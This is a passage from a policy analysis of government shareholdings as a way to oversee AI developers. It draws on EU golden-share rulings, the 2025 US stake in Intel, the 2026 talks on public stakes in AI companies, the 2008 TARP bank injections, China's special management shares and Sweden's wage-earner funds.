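Belgium's criteria may not have been much clearer than France's. "The national interest in the energy sector" is narrower than "the national interest", but a minister could still interpret it broadly. The judges relied partly on the Belgian government's statement, which the Commission didn't contradict, that any objection would come with formal reasons and be open to effective review. The Commission also failed to show that a milder measure would work. It had suggested long-term planning, licences and precise standards for energy companies, but the judges doubted that planning or licences would allow a quick enough reaction, and they thought precise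 standards might restrict companies even more than an occasional veto. Belgium's power was better designed than France's, but the Commission's case against it may also have been weaker.

### Spain and Britain try other defences

Five privatised Spanish companies needed government approval for mergers, break-ups and certain asset sales: Repsol (oil), Endesa (electricity), Telefónica (telecoms), Argentaria (banking) and Tabacalera (tobacco). Spain argued that these powers protected strategic interests and the continuity of public services. *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003), the Court of Justice's press summary of two judgments from May 2003, explains that the court rejected this defence outright for the bank and the tobacco company because neither existed to provide a public service.

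The court accepted that a threat to supplies of oil, electricity or telecoms could justify some restriction. But Spain required companies to get approval in advance for fundamental decisions and gave officials very broad discretion. Companies could probably challenge a refusal in court, but the law didn't give judges precise enough criteria to review it. The powers would expire after ten years, but that didn't excuse the breach of the treaty.

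Britain took a riskier line over BAA, whose golden share let the government block the sale of an airport and whose articles capped any investor at 15 percent of the votes. The government argued that these were private company rules, like those any company's owners might adopt, and that they didn't affect access to the market. It chose not to argue that they served an overriding public interest.

The court rejected the argument that the restrictions came from the normal operation of company law, and so never considered whether a veto over the sale of Heathrow might be justified. According to *Vrij verkeer van kapitaal*, a European Commission notice, the judges rejected it because the British government had acted as a public authority. Under the Airports Act, a minister had the power to approve BAA's articles of association before the company was sold.

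The Law Gazette's *Golden shares* pointed out that Britain could still try to justify its golden shares in other companies. Britain kept those in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, where its case was stronger because the EU treaty has a separate exception for arms production, but announced in September 2003 that it would give up the one in BAA. Davies records worries in Britain after the ruling that BAA would become vulnerable to a hostile bid. A group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006.

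### The Netherlands and Volkswagen

When the Dutch government began selling shares in the national post and telecoms company in 1994, it created a golden share for itself. After the company split in 1998, the government had a golden share in both KPN, the telecoms company, and TPG, the postal company. It could veto mergers, new share issues, some dividends and large investments that would weaken the companies' finances. By 2003 it also held about 20 percent of KPN's ordinary shares and 35 percent of TPG's, which already gave it considerable influence.

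The government had agreed with both companies to use the golden shares sparingly and never to fend off a hostile takeover. It argued that the shares weren't state measures. The Court of Justice disagreed, because the state had written the shares into the companies' articles of association during the privatisation.

The Dutch government offered no public-interest defence for the KPN share. It defended the TPG share as a way to keep solvent the only Dutch company that could provide a postal service to everyone. The judges accepted that aim, but the veto also covered parts of TPG's business unrelated to that service. The government didn't have to follow precise criteria or give reasons, so no court could review its decisions properly.

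Germany's case concerned a 1960 law on the carmaker Volkswagen rather than a golden share. When the law was passed, the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony each held 20 percent of the company. No shareholder could cast more than 20 percent of the votes, however many shares it owned. Important resolutions needed 80 percent support, compared with 75 percent under ordinary German law, so an owner with just over 20 percent could block them. The federal government and Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board as long as they held any shares.

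Under those rules, a bidder could buy 60 percent of Volkswagen and still have only 20 percent of the votes. The German government argued that the rules protected workers, jobs and small shareholders. The Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007) shows that the judges didn't reject those aims. The government lost because it hadn't explained why achieving them required giving public shareholders such a strong position.

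Germany then repealed the voting cap and the board seats but kept the 80 percent rule. The Commission went back to court and asked for a fine of more than €280,000 a day, but it lost. According to the Court of Justice's *La Cour de justice rejette le recours formé par la Commission* (2013), the 2007 ruling had condemned the 80 percent rule only in combination with the voting cap, so Germany had fully complied.

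Lower Saxony, which still owned about 20 percent, therefore kept its power to block important decisions. This suggests that a government is safer with a large block of ordinary shares, and a voting rule that any other large shareholder can also use, than with rights that only the government has. It doesn't prove that such a rule is lawful by itself. According to the court's adviser, whose opinion is reported in Agence Europe's *moves to reject commissions action on vw law*, the only question in the case was whether Germany had complied with the earlier ruling.

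The court remained strict in later cases. *Recent golden share cases in the jurisprudence of the Court of Justice* cites the Commission's 2005 view that EU law allows governments special rights only in exceptional cases. Some governments have since replaced their golden shares with golden powers, which cover a whole sector and don't require the state to own anything.

### Is it easier to defend owning the whole company?

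Governments often defended golden shares by citing Article 345 of the treaty, which leaves member states free to choose between public and private ownership. They reasoned that if a state may own an oil company outright, it should be allowed to sell most of the company and keep a veto.

One of the court's advocates general, senior lawyers who propose a ruling before the judges decide, had some sympathy with this. The Court of Justice's *Opinion of Advocate General Dámaso Ruiz-Járabo Colomer* (2001) concluded that golden shares were not in themselves contrary to EU law, and that states could organise the ownership of strategic companies if they didn't discriminate against citizens of other member states. The judges did not follow this advice in 2002. According to the court's press summary of his 2003 opinion, he also proposed dismissing the case against Spain, but the judges disagreed again.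 In their view, a state that lets private investors into a company has to respect their rights under the treaty.

The court considered the limits of Article 345 in *Staat der Nederlanden v Essent NV* (2013). Dutch law required public bodies to own all local electricity and gas networks. It also banned network operators from belonging to the same group as companies that produced or sold energy. To comply, the energy company Essent split in two in 2009. Public authorities kept the network business, and the German group RWE bought the rest, according to the Court of Justice's *Restrictions on the free movement of capital* (2013). Essent and two other companies argued that the law broke the rules on capital.

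The judges confirmed that the EU treaties don't generally prevent a country from nationalising companies. But a ban on private owners restricts investment, so the Dutch government still had to justify it. Sanchez-Graells stresses this need for justification in *Neutrality of ownership is not unconditional*, and *No Privatisation in the Service of Fair Competition* (2014) also reads the ruling as limiting a state's choice of ownership.

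The ruling also helped the Dutch government. The judges said the government's reasons for choosing public ownership could count as a justification. They also distinguished a complete ban on private owners from special privileges for the state as one shareholder in a privatised company. They left the final decision to the Dutch supreme court, which upheld the law in 2015.

So complete public ownership is probably easier to defend in the EU than a small share with large powers, although it is the bigger intervention. This makes some sense, because a state that owns all of a company has put up all the money and takes all the risk, while a state with a golden share relies on other people's money and keeps the power to overrule them.

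But *Essent* is a limited precedent for AI. The Dutch networks were already publicly owned, so the ban on private owners didn't force the state to buy out private shareholders. Each area also has only one electricity network, which is a traditional reason for public ownership, whereas AI developers compete. A government that wanted to own them would need another reason, such as safety, and would normally have to pay for them.

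A stake of half the ordinary shares falls between these cases. If a government bought half of a developer at the market price and had half the votes, its influence would match its investment, so the main objection to the KPN and Volkswagen rules wouldn't apply. A law that took half the shares without payment would give investors a strong reason not to invest. The government couldn't defend that law by saying that the public needs the money, unless the court accepted the stake as a genuine tax, for which the treaty has a separate exception. None of these judgments settles whether such a stake would count as a tax.

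### A special share in Mistral

Mistral is a Paris company that trains its own large AI models. In 2025 the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in it. If the French parliament passed a law giving the state a special share in Mistral, with a veto over the company's main decisions, France would have to justify the law, because it would be a state measure and the veto could deter other foreign investors.

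The table applies the test to two possible versions of the share.

| | Open-ended veto | Narrow safety veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the minister can stop | Any major decision that harms the national interest | The release of a model that fails a published test for helping people attack power or water systems |
| Procedure | Mistral waits for approval, with no deadline | Mistral gives notice and can release the model unless the minister objects within ten working days |
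| Public interest | Unclear; it could be security, jobs or keeping the company French | Public security, if the danger is serious |
| No more than necessary | No, because it covers decisions that pose no danger | Arguable |
| Criteria known in advance | None | The published test |
| Review by a court | A judge has no standard to apply | The minister gives written reasons and Mistral can make an urgent appeal |

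The open-ended veto would almost certainly fail, for the same reasons as the one in Elf. The narrow veto copies most of Belgium's procedure and has a much better chance, but it would still face difficulties that didn't arise with the Belgian gas companies.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, as Mistral has often done, a government can't take the model back because anyone can keep a copy. The minister would therefore need to object before the release, which makes the veto look more like a requirement for approval. The Belgian case helps France somewhat, because the court accepted that a request to annul a board decision suspended it for a few days. The court might accept a delay of ten working days, but probably not an indefinite one.

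The coverage gap could also become a legal problem. A veto has to be suited to its aim, and Mistral's lawyers could argue that stopping its model protects nobody if people in France can use an equally dangerous one from an American or Chinese developer. Distrigaz couldn't easily make that argument, because its pipelines were part of Belgium's main gas infrastructure. The French government would have a stronger case if Mistral's model were more dangerous than anything else available, or if other developers faced similar limits.

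The EU's AI Act may be an even bigger obstacle. In the Dutch case, the court said a government can rely on a public interest only to the extent that EU-wide rules don't already protect that interest. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, and it puts the Commission in charge of enforcement. Mistral could argue that this leaves no room for a separate French veto on the same grounds. France would probably answer that national security remains each member state's responsibility, and that its veto deals with threats to French infrastructure that the Commission might not act on within ten days.

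## How did the US government get its stake in Intel, and would AI developers agree to the same?

In August 2025 the US government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in return for grants it had already promised the company. The Financial Express counts this deal among the main models for public stakes in AI companies. The deal required only a company that needed something from the government, not a new law, a takeover or a change to Intel's charter.

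### Turning grants into shares

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provides grants for building chip factories in the United States. In November 2024 the Commerce Department signed a contract to pay Intel as its projects reached milestones. Intel had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration paused the rest to renegotiate, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

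Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors about the deal, sets out what each side agreed to give. Part of the government's money came from Secure Enclave, a programme for making secure chips for the military.

| Source of the money | Amount | New shares for the government | Price per share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remaining CHIPS Act grants | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million | $20.00 |
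| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 |

The government got the first group of shares when it paid the grants. The Secure Enclave shares went into escrow, where a third party holds them and releases them as Intel receives the money. If Intel never receives some of that money, whatever the reason, the government still gets half of the matching shares without paying for them.

The stake is passive. According to Intel's announcement, the government has no board seat and no right to inside information. It must vote for the directors and proposals that Intel's board recommends, and against any others. It can vote freely in a few cases, such as a proposal that would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government.

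This makes Intel's directors harder to remove. If all shareholders voted, a rival group of investors would need about 55 percent of the votes outside the government's block to win a majority.

One term discourages Intel from giving up majority ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and other companies. The government received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at a fixed price of $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in the foundry business falls below 51 percent. The warrant expires in August 2030.

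The size of this penalty depends on the share price. At $25 a share, the government would gain $5 on each share it bought, or about $1.2 billion. At $57.40, the price in late November 2026, it would gain about $9 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. If the price fell below $20, the government would gain nothing by using the warrant, so there would be no penalty.

A government could ask an AI developer for a similar warrant, which it could use only if the company released a model that had failed an agreed safety test. The company's owners would then have a financial reason to care about the test, even if the government had no vote. But the government would make money whenever the company broke the rule, so someone outside the Treasury would need to judge the test.

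### Conditions that the government gave up

The original grants came with conditions on what Intel did. A second filing, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal, lists the ones that the Commerce Department dropped:

- the project milestones that Intel had to reach before it was paid
- a share for the government in each project's cash flow above a certain level
- workforce policies that went beyond what the law requires.

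The government also gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid. It kept some limits, including a ban on spending the grants on dividends or share buybacks and restrictions on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries.

So the government ended up with a large financial interest in Intel but less control over how the company used the money. Supporters of public stakes in AI often hope that owning shares will give the government more control. A grant contract can require a safety test or an outside inspection without giving the government any shares, and in Intel's case the shares replaced conditions of that kind.

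### How much choice did Intel have?

In early August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan met Trump in the Oval Office on 11 August. China Money Network's *Intel's China Ties Drew Trump's Scrutiny as CHIPS Funds Were Held* (2026) reports that Tan defended his experience in China as a strength and promised in a letter to give up his holdings there. Trump later said he had asked for 10 percent of Intel at the meeting. Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025) quotes him as saying that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job".

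About a week later, the Commerce Department made its offer through David Shapiro, the lawyer whom Trump later put on US Steel's board. Court papers that became public in November 2026 include Intel's notes of a call between Shapiro and its finance chief. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rejection will have consequences'* that Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. He accepted that the board could say no, but said rejection would have consequences he couldn't predict. He also hinted that friendly officials could help Intel, for example in winning customers.

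The board's minutes describe the terms as unattractive in their current form. The directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers now argue that the board negotiated better terms, including the immediate release of the grants.

Both accounts could be true, but the price makes the deal hard to see as an ordinary sale of shares. Trump valued the stake at about $11 billion on the day of the deal, and the government paid for it with $8.9 billion that it had already awarded to Intel. If Intel had only wanted cash, it could probably have sold new shares to private investors on better terms. Nvidia paid $23.28 a share in a deal that closed that December. Intel's directors presumably also valued looser conditions, the government's goodwill and avoiding whatever consequences a refusal might have brought.

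### Was the deal legal?

Intel warned investors in a filing that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the board and the Commerce Department in March 2026. He argues that no law allows the government to acquire Intel's stock, so the board had no authority to issue it. He also objects that the directors got a voting agreement that protects their own positions. Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department moved the case from Delaware's business court to federal court in April. The defendants have asked the federal judge to dismiss the case, and he is due to hear arguments on 10 December 2026. The Justice Department says the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement.

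Laura Taylor-Kale, an assistant secretary of defence under Biden, welcomed the lawsuit. In *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* (2026), she points out that Congress has given only a handful of agencies the power to hold shares, among them the International Development Finance Corporation and the Small Business Administration. Earlier administrations used the CHIPS Act and similar laws for grants and loans. She objects more to the lack of rules than to public ownership, which she thinks could help secure supplies the country's defence depends on. She wants Congress to define when the government may take a stake and to ban conflicts of interest.

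Former officials at the Commerce Department, which runs the grant programme, have other complaints. One told *Wired* that the administration wants companies to give back to the government "in cash", according to Raw Story's *Insider reveals 'in cash' demand behind Trump's chipmaker 'extortion' deals* (2026). The criticism has some merit, because Congress created the grants to get factories built, and Intel no longer has to reach construction milestones to be paid. But some officials had doubted whether Intel should get grants at all, and a former official recalled colleagues who saw the company as a "failing incumbent". If a government pays such a company anyway, it has a fair reason to want shares in return.

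### What the stake is worth

Intel's shares closed at $57.40 on 27 November 2026, which made the government's 433.3 million shares, including any still in escrow, worth about $25 billion. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) values the same shares at about $61 billion at their peak on 22 June and $24 billion on 6 November. Most of the fall came within two weeks, after Intel published a disappointing forecast and chip shares in general fell.

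Even after that fall, the government has a paper gain of about $16 billion over the grants it converted. If it had paid the grants under the old contract, it would own no shares. The deal has been a good investment so far, but one success doesn't show that such deals usually make money. The government lost about $10 billion on its rescue of General Motors, for example (Fortune, 2025).

The government has been free to sell its Intel shares since the first anniversary of the deal, but only through offerings to a broad group of investors, so it can't sell the whole stake to one buyer.

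### What else can a government trade for shares?

The Intel deal is one of several in which the government offered a company something it wanted in exchange for equity. It traded merger approval for its golden share in US Steel. The Defense Department became the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths in California, as part of a multibillion-dollar support package. In 2026 the Commerce Department promised grants to nine quantum computing companies in return for shares.

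David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended the Intel deal by arguing that taxpayers who hand out billions should get some of the gains. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America, Incorporated* quotes him adding that having to give up equity also discourages companies from asking for public money. Neither argument applies well to AI developers, because the largest ones are privately funded. Alphabet, Google's parent company, was raising $84.75 billion from investors in June 2026, nearly ten times what Intel got in the deal.

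Most AI developers have no large unpaid grant to convert into shares, so the government would have to offer something else in exchange. The table lists the most likely offers and each company's attitude to public stakes in June and July 2026.

| Developer | What it wants from the federal government | Attitude to giving up equity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Permission to release its strongest models widely; possibly loan guarantees for chip plants | Proposed the idea |
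| Anthropic | Freedom from export controls on its models | Said it was not in talks about equity |
| Google | Good outcomes in antitrust cases; approval for acquisitions | Had not confirmed taking part |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud contracts | Reportedly showed little interest |
| Meta | Approval for acquisitions; permits and power for data centres | Reportedly showed little interest |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Launch contracts with NASA and the military; launch and satellite licences | Had not confirmed taking part |

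They all also need chips, most of which come from Asia, so tariffs matter to every company in the table.

The government's strongest bargaining tool is probably its power to delay or restrict a model. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then lifted the controls around 1 July. At that time the White House was also deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. A developer that has just spent billions of dollars training a model might give up some shares to release it a few months earlier.

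But such a trade would defeat the purpose of the restriction. Owning 5 percent of the company's stock doesn't make a dangerous model safer, and the government has no good reason to hold back a model that is already safe enough to release. The trade would also be legally riskier than the Intel deal, because the law normally limits the grounds an agency may consider when it restricts a product, and getting shares is unlikely to be one of them.

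### The talks of 2026

Sam Altman first suggested public stakes in AI companies to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI*. In April 2026 OpenAI published its proposal for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in frontier developers and other companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households. SiliconANGLE's *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (2026) adds that OpenAI would donate some of its own shares to the government to help finance such a fund.

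Trump confirmed the talks on 5 June, a few days after Senator Sanders announced his bill for a 50 percent stake. Trump spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" and said he and Sanders weren't so far apart on the economics. He expected to meet all the big AI companies the following week.

The administration hadn't decided what to do with the shares. *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* (Harvey, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a national investment fund. Semafor also reported that it would be very hard to persuade any company except OpenAI to accept the plan.

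Anthropic said it was not discussing equity with the administration. It was exploring what it called a digital dividend, which would pay Americans from taxes on the AI industry. Such taxes would also raise money from companies that would not give up shares voluntarily.

On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) values that stake at $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's last funding round. That is about $320 per American household. A 5 percent stake in Anthropic would have been worth $48.25 billion.

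It isn't clear whether OpenAI made its offer conditional on other companies doing the same. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* describes similar stakes from other developers as the goal, and the talks as very preliminary. If the offer is strictly conditional, any one of the other companies could block the plan by refusing. If OpenAI only hopes that others will follow, the government could end up with 5 percent of OpenAI and no stake in any other AI developer.

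The talks don't seem to have led to a deal with any AI developer by early December 2026. Axios and Deutscher both expected a deal to require an act of Congress. If so, bargaining loses much of its advantage over a compulsory stake, although Congress would presumably find it easier to accept a gift of stock than to order companies to hand over half of theirs.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that feature most in the debate, had both filed confidentially for stock market listings by June, and Anthropic has since published its filing. A listing would let the government buy ordinary shares without asking the company, provided it had the money and the legal authority. It would also bring in thousands of new shareholders, any of whom might sue, as Paisner did, if the board gave shares away.

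OpenAI and Anthropic have some protection against such a lawsuit because they are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in its charter, so they could defend a gift to a public fund more easily than the boards of Google or Meta, which would have to explain what their shareholders got for it. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration.

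### Would refusing pay?

The Next Web says that under Altman's voluntary version, the industry would decide how large the fund was. In the chip industry, not every company wanted to give the government a stake. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, also had a CHIPS Act award. According to Fast Company Middle East, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that TSMC resisted giving up any equity, even if that meant losing the money. TSMC was highly profitable and could build its factories without the grants, while Intel was struggling and its chief executive was under personal attack from the president.

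In the simplest case, giving the government 5 percent of an AI developer costs the existing owners 5 percent of the company's value. They should refuse if they expect to lose less than that by displeasing the government.

If Oak, one of the five imaginary developers in the earlier example, were worth $800 billion, a 5 percent stake would cost its owners $40 billion. If the government punished Oak for refusing by delaying its new model for three months, Oak would lose about $4.5 billion in revenue, so its owners would be much better off refusing. An open-ended ban would be different because an AI company's value depends on many years of future sales, and a lasting loss of 5 percent of its expected profits would cancel the benefit of refusing.

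A developer that refused might even gain customers. Intel warned that the government's stake could hurt its business abroad, where it made 76 percent of its sales, for example by subjecting it to foreign subsidy laws. A European ministry choosing between two equally good models might prefer the one whose developer isn't partly owned by the US government.

But the government might favour the companies it partly owns. Before the Intel deal closed, some analysts wondered whether companies seeking Trump's approval would order more of Intel's chips, and Shapiro's remark about customers suggests that officials had thought of this too. The same could happen with AI contracts. David Sherman, a strategist at the computing company io.net, told Axios that a stake in OpenAI would give one company "a government stamp of approval". The concern is reasonable, though his company has its own interest in the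 market. If the government owned part of only one or two developers, its finances and reputation would depend on their success, giving it a reason to protect them from their competitors.

Under a voluntary scheme, a company loses nothing by refusing if officials treat all developers alike, so some developers will stay out. If officials punish those that refuse, more will join, but the scheme will then be voluntary only in the sense that Intel's deal was. Officials would also be using powers meant for safety or trade to collect shares, which would make it harder to trust their decisions about which models are safe.

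OpenAI could afford to give the government a stake even if no other developer did. It would issue new shares, and the cost would fall on its investors and on employees who own stock. Because OpenAI would not pay cash, it would have as much money for chips and staff as before. For the same reason, the gift would put no competitive pressure on Google or Meta to match it.

Even if every developer gave up 5 percent on Intel's terms, the government would have no board seat and no right to see test results, and it would have to vote with management. It would still have a financial reason to avoid delays in releasing models. If holding back a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, a 5 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion.

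## Has any government taken stakes across a whole industry?

Governments have nationalised whole industries, as Britain did with coal in 1947 and Mexico with its private banks in 1982. They much less often take a stake in every company and leave the rest to private owners. Britain's golden shares in water and electricity came close, but only because the state had owned those companies first.

Four other cases are worth comparing with the proposals for AI: large American banks in 2008, Chinese internet companies since about 2015, Swedish industry in the 1970s and 1980s, and American quantum computing companies in 2026.

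### Nine banks in one afternoon

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, banks became afraid to lend to each other. On 3 October Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), with up to $700 billion to spend on the crisis. Nine days later the treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, phoned the heads of nine large banks and asked them to come to Washington the next day.

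The meeting started at 3 p.m., and by 6:25 p.m. all nine banks had agreed to sell shares to the government, for a total of $125 billion. Treasury staff had set aside nine private offices so that the bankers could call their boards, according to *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), a report by SIGTARP, the programme's official auditor. CNN's *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout* (2009) says each banker got a one-page form with the bank's name and the sum handwritten on it.

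Officials chose the nine institutions for their importance to the financial system rather than their health. Four were commercial banks, three were investment banks, and two, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon, processed transactions for other financial firms. According to SIGTARP, the nine held about 75 percent of the assets of US-owned banks. *US Capital Purchase Program*, a case study by Lawson and Kulam (2021), gives their share as 55 percent of all US banking assets.

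Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo got $25 billion each, and State Street got the least, $2 billion. Some of the nine banks were much stronger than others, but officials wanted them all to take the money. If only the weak banks had accepted, investors would have known which they were and might have pulled their money out. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, told SIGTARP that officials treated the nine alike to avoid marking any one as weak and causing a panic.

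Accounts differ on whether the banks had a choice. Paulson's talking points included a warning to any reluctant banker that "your regulator will require it in any circumstance". One executive told SIGTARP that he didn't think the banks could refuse, while a regulator who was at the meeting said the government didn't force anyone. Other executives liked the terms, and one recalled colleagues calling the funds "cheap money".

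The new law authorised the Treasury to buy shares but didn't oblige any bank to sell them. Regulators can order a bank to raise more capital, but a strong bank could have tried to raise it from private investors, so the threat may have been weaker than it sounded. Still, few bankers would have wanted to test it during a panic, with their regulators in the room.

### What the Treasury got for its money

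The Treasury bought preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders get anything. The dividend was 5 percent a year, rising to 9 percent after five years to encourage banks to repay. The shares carried no votes, except on a few matters affecting the Treasury's investment. If a bank missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could appoint two directors. Banks also had to accept limits on executive pay and get permission to buy back shares or raise ordinary dividends.

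The government wanted the banks to lend more, and the banks promised in writing to "expand the flow of credit". But Lawson and Kulam note that the Treasury never required them to use the money for loans, and that the programme's effect on lending is unclear. The government had invested in most of the industry without getting an enforceable right to more lending.

After the first nine, other banks could apply. In the end 707 of the country's more than 8,000 banks and savings institutions took $204.9 billion. Foreign banks weren't eligible. ProPublica's *Capital Purchase Program* reports that some investment banks, credit card companies and insurers turned themselves into bank holding companies to take part. They did so because the programme offered cheap money. A scheme that took shares without paying would give companies a reason to change their legal form to stay out.

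The original terms barred banks from repaying within three years unless they raised new private capital. In February 2009 Congress removed the waiting period but tightened the limits on pay. Five of the nine banks repaid the government on 17 June, eight months after the meeting. Bank of America, which had absorbed Merrill Lynch, and Wells Fargo followed in December. The Treasury recovered the last of its original investment in Citigroup a year later.

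According to SIGTARP's *Exiting TARP* (2011), the big banks wanted to escape both the pay limits and the stigma of government support, and they worried about being the last to leave. Regulators let some of them leave on easier terms than those set a few weeks earlier. Taking the money together had hidden which banks were weak, but once the strongest had repaid, staying in the programme made a bank look weak.

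The Treasury had recovered $226.8 billion by 2020, more than it invested. The programme worked well as a way to calm a panic and get the money back, but it doesn't show that a government can keep a stake in every large company in an industry once those companies can afford to buy it out.

### One percent of China's internet companies

Chinese state investors have bought small stakes, usually 1 percent, in subsidiaries of the country's big internet groups. These special management shares work like golden shares because they carry much more power than their size suggests. The state has commonly used them to influence private news and content companies since 2015, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023).

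A Chinese state investor bought into a unit of the social network Weibo in April 2020. It got the right to appoint one of the unit's three directors, according to a company filing reported by NDTV. A similar deal with ByteDance, which owns TikTok, followed in April 2021. In January 2023, a fund set up by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary. The NZ Herald reported that the aim was tighter control over content on Alibaba's video service and web browser. The subsidiary got a new director with the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator.

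The state chose these companies for what they publish. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content. A year later the internet regulator ordered all online news services to adopt the system, according to *China's Use of Golden Shares*, a blog post by Sayari, which sells corporate data. Oster and Osawa describe the ByteDance stake as part of an effort to oversee all social media and news. Companies in other businesses have mostly stayed outside the system. Even at Alibaba, the state bought into a subsidiary, not the parent company, which has the huge online shopping business.

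Angela Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese regulation, said in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the ByteDance and Weibo stakes let the government appoint a director, veto important decisions and have a more direct say over content. The terms of many other deals are unclear.

It is also hard to tell how much the shares add to the state's power. Platforms would have strong reasons to obey Chinese officials even if the state owned no shares, because officials can already order them to delete posts, and can fine them or shut them down. A director probably helps officials learn about plans earlier and object before anything is published.

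### Do China's special shares extend to AI?

The Chinese state holds special shares in parts of ByteDance and Alibaba, which both train advanced AI models. But the known deals were about news, video and social media. There seems to be no public evidence that officials have used such a share to change how a company trains, tests or releases an AI model, or that they have taken a special share in a company that mainly builds AI.

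The state has instead become an ordinary investor in DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round in June 2026, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). A national AI fund with 60 billion yuan of initial capital was reportedly finalising talks to join that round. State-backed institutions also took part in a later round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*.

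In an article for The Wire China, Zhang argues that the national fund's investment is meant to align DeepSeek's products with the rest of China's AI industry, especially its domestically made chips. If so, the investment would influence the developer's conduct, though not on safety. But DeepSeek was working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei before the fund invested, so it might have made the same choices anyway.

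China could probably take a special share in every domestic AI developer. A Chinese company would have little chance of defeating such a demand in court or through an election. But the government has less need for these shares, because chatbot makers must already go through an official security review before offering their services to the public.

### Sweden's plan to make companies issue shares

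Sweden came closest to a compulsory stake in most large companies, but its parliament never passed the compulsory part. In the 1970s Swedish unions held down wage demands at the most profitable companies so that workers in different industries would get similar raises. This left successful exporters with extra profits, which benefited their shareholders. Rudolf Meidner, chief economist of the main union confederation, LO, wanted workers to share in those profits and gain power over the companies.

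Meidner's 1975 plan applied to companies with more than a set number of employees, either 50 or 100. Each year they would issue new shares worth 10 to 20 percent of their profits and give them to funds controlled by the unions. This would dilute existing shareholders' stakes without taking cash from the companies.

Suppose a company's yearly profit is 10 percent of its value, and each year it gives the funds shares worth a fifth of that profit. The funds then receive 2 percent of the company each year, and everyone else's combined holding shrinks by a fiftieth. The funds would reach a majority in the 35th year. If the profit were 20 percent of the company's value, they would reach it in the 17th. A company that made no profit would give the funds no shares, however large it was.

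Taking control was part of the funds' purpose. *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* (Westerberg, 2022), a history based on the funds' own archives, quotes Meidner telling a union magazine that "we cannot change society without also changing ownership". Ikebe says in *Contradictions of Social Democracy*, a dissertation on the plan, that the funds would have become majority owners of much of Swedish business within a few decades.

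LO endorsed the plan in 1976, but leaders of its political ally, the Social Democratic Party, thought it was too radical. A joint version in 1978 kept the compulsory shares but covered only companies with more than 500 employees. In 1981 the party and LO dropped the compulsory shares and decided that the funds should buy shares at market prices instead.

The law parliament passed in December 1983 created five regional funds. Companies paid for them through a small payroll charge and a 20 percent tax on profits above 500,000 kronor. Each fund could receive about 400 million kronor a year until 1990, but could hold no more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company. It could pass up to half of those votes to the local union. Union representatives held seven of the nine seats on each fund's board.

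Business owners fought even this weaker version. On 4 October 1983 between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched against the funds in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. The employers' campaign had begun in 1978, and opposition in the polls rose from 38 to 57 percent between September 1981 and August 1982. The Social Democrats still won the elections of 1982 and 1985, and voters ranked other issues higher than the funds. The campaign probably helped weaken the plan, but so did the doubts of the party's own leaders.

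By the end of 1991 the five funds together owned 2.6 percent of the Stockholm stock market. Together they could have had a strong position in some companies, but they never combined their votes. In 1990 one fund, a large investor in the clothing company H&M, wanted to put an outside candidate on the company's board, but the majority owner refused.

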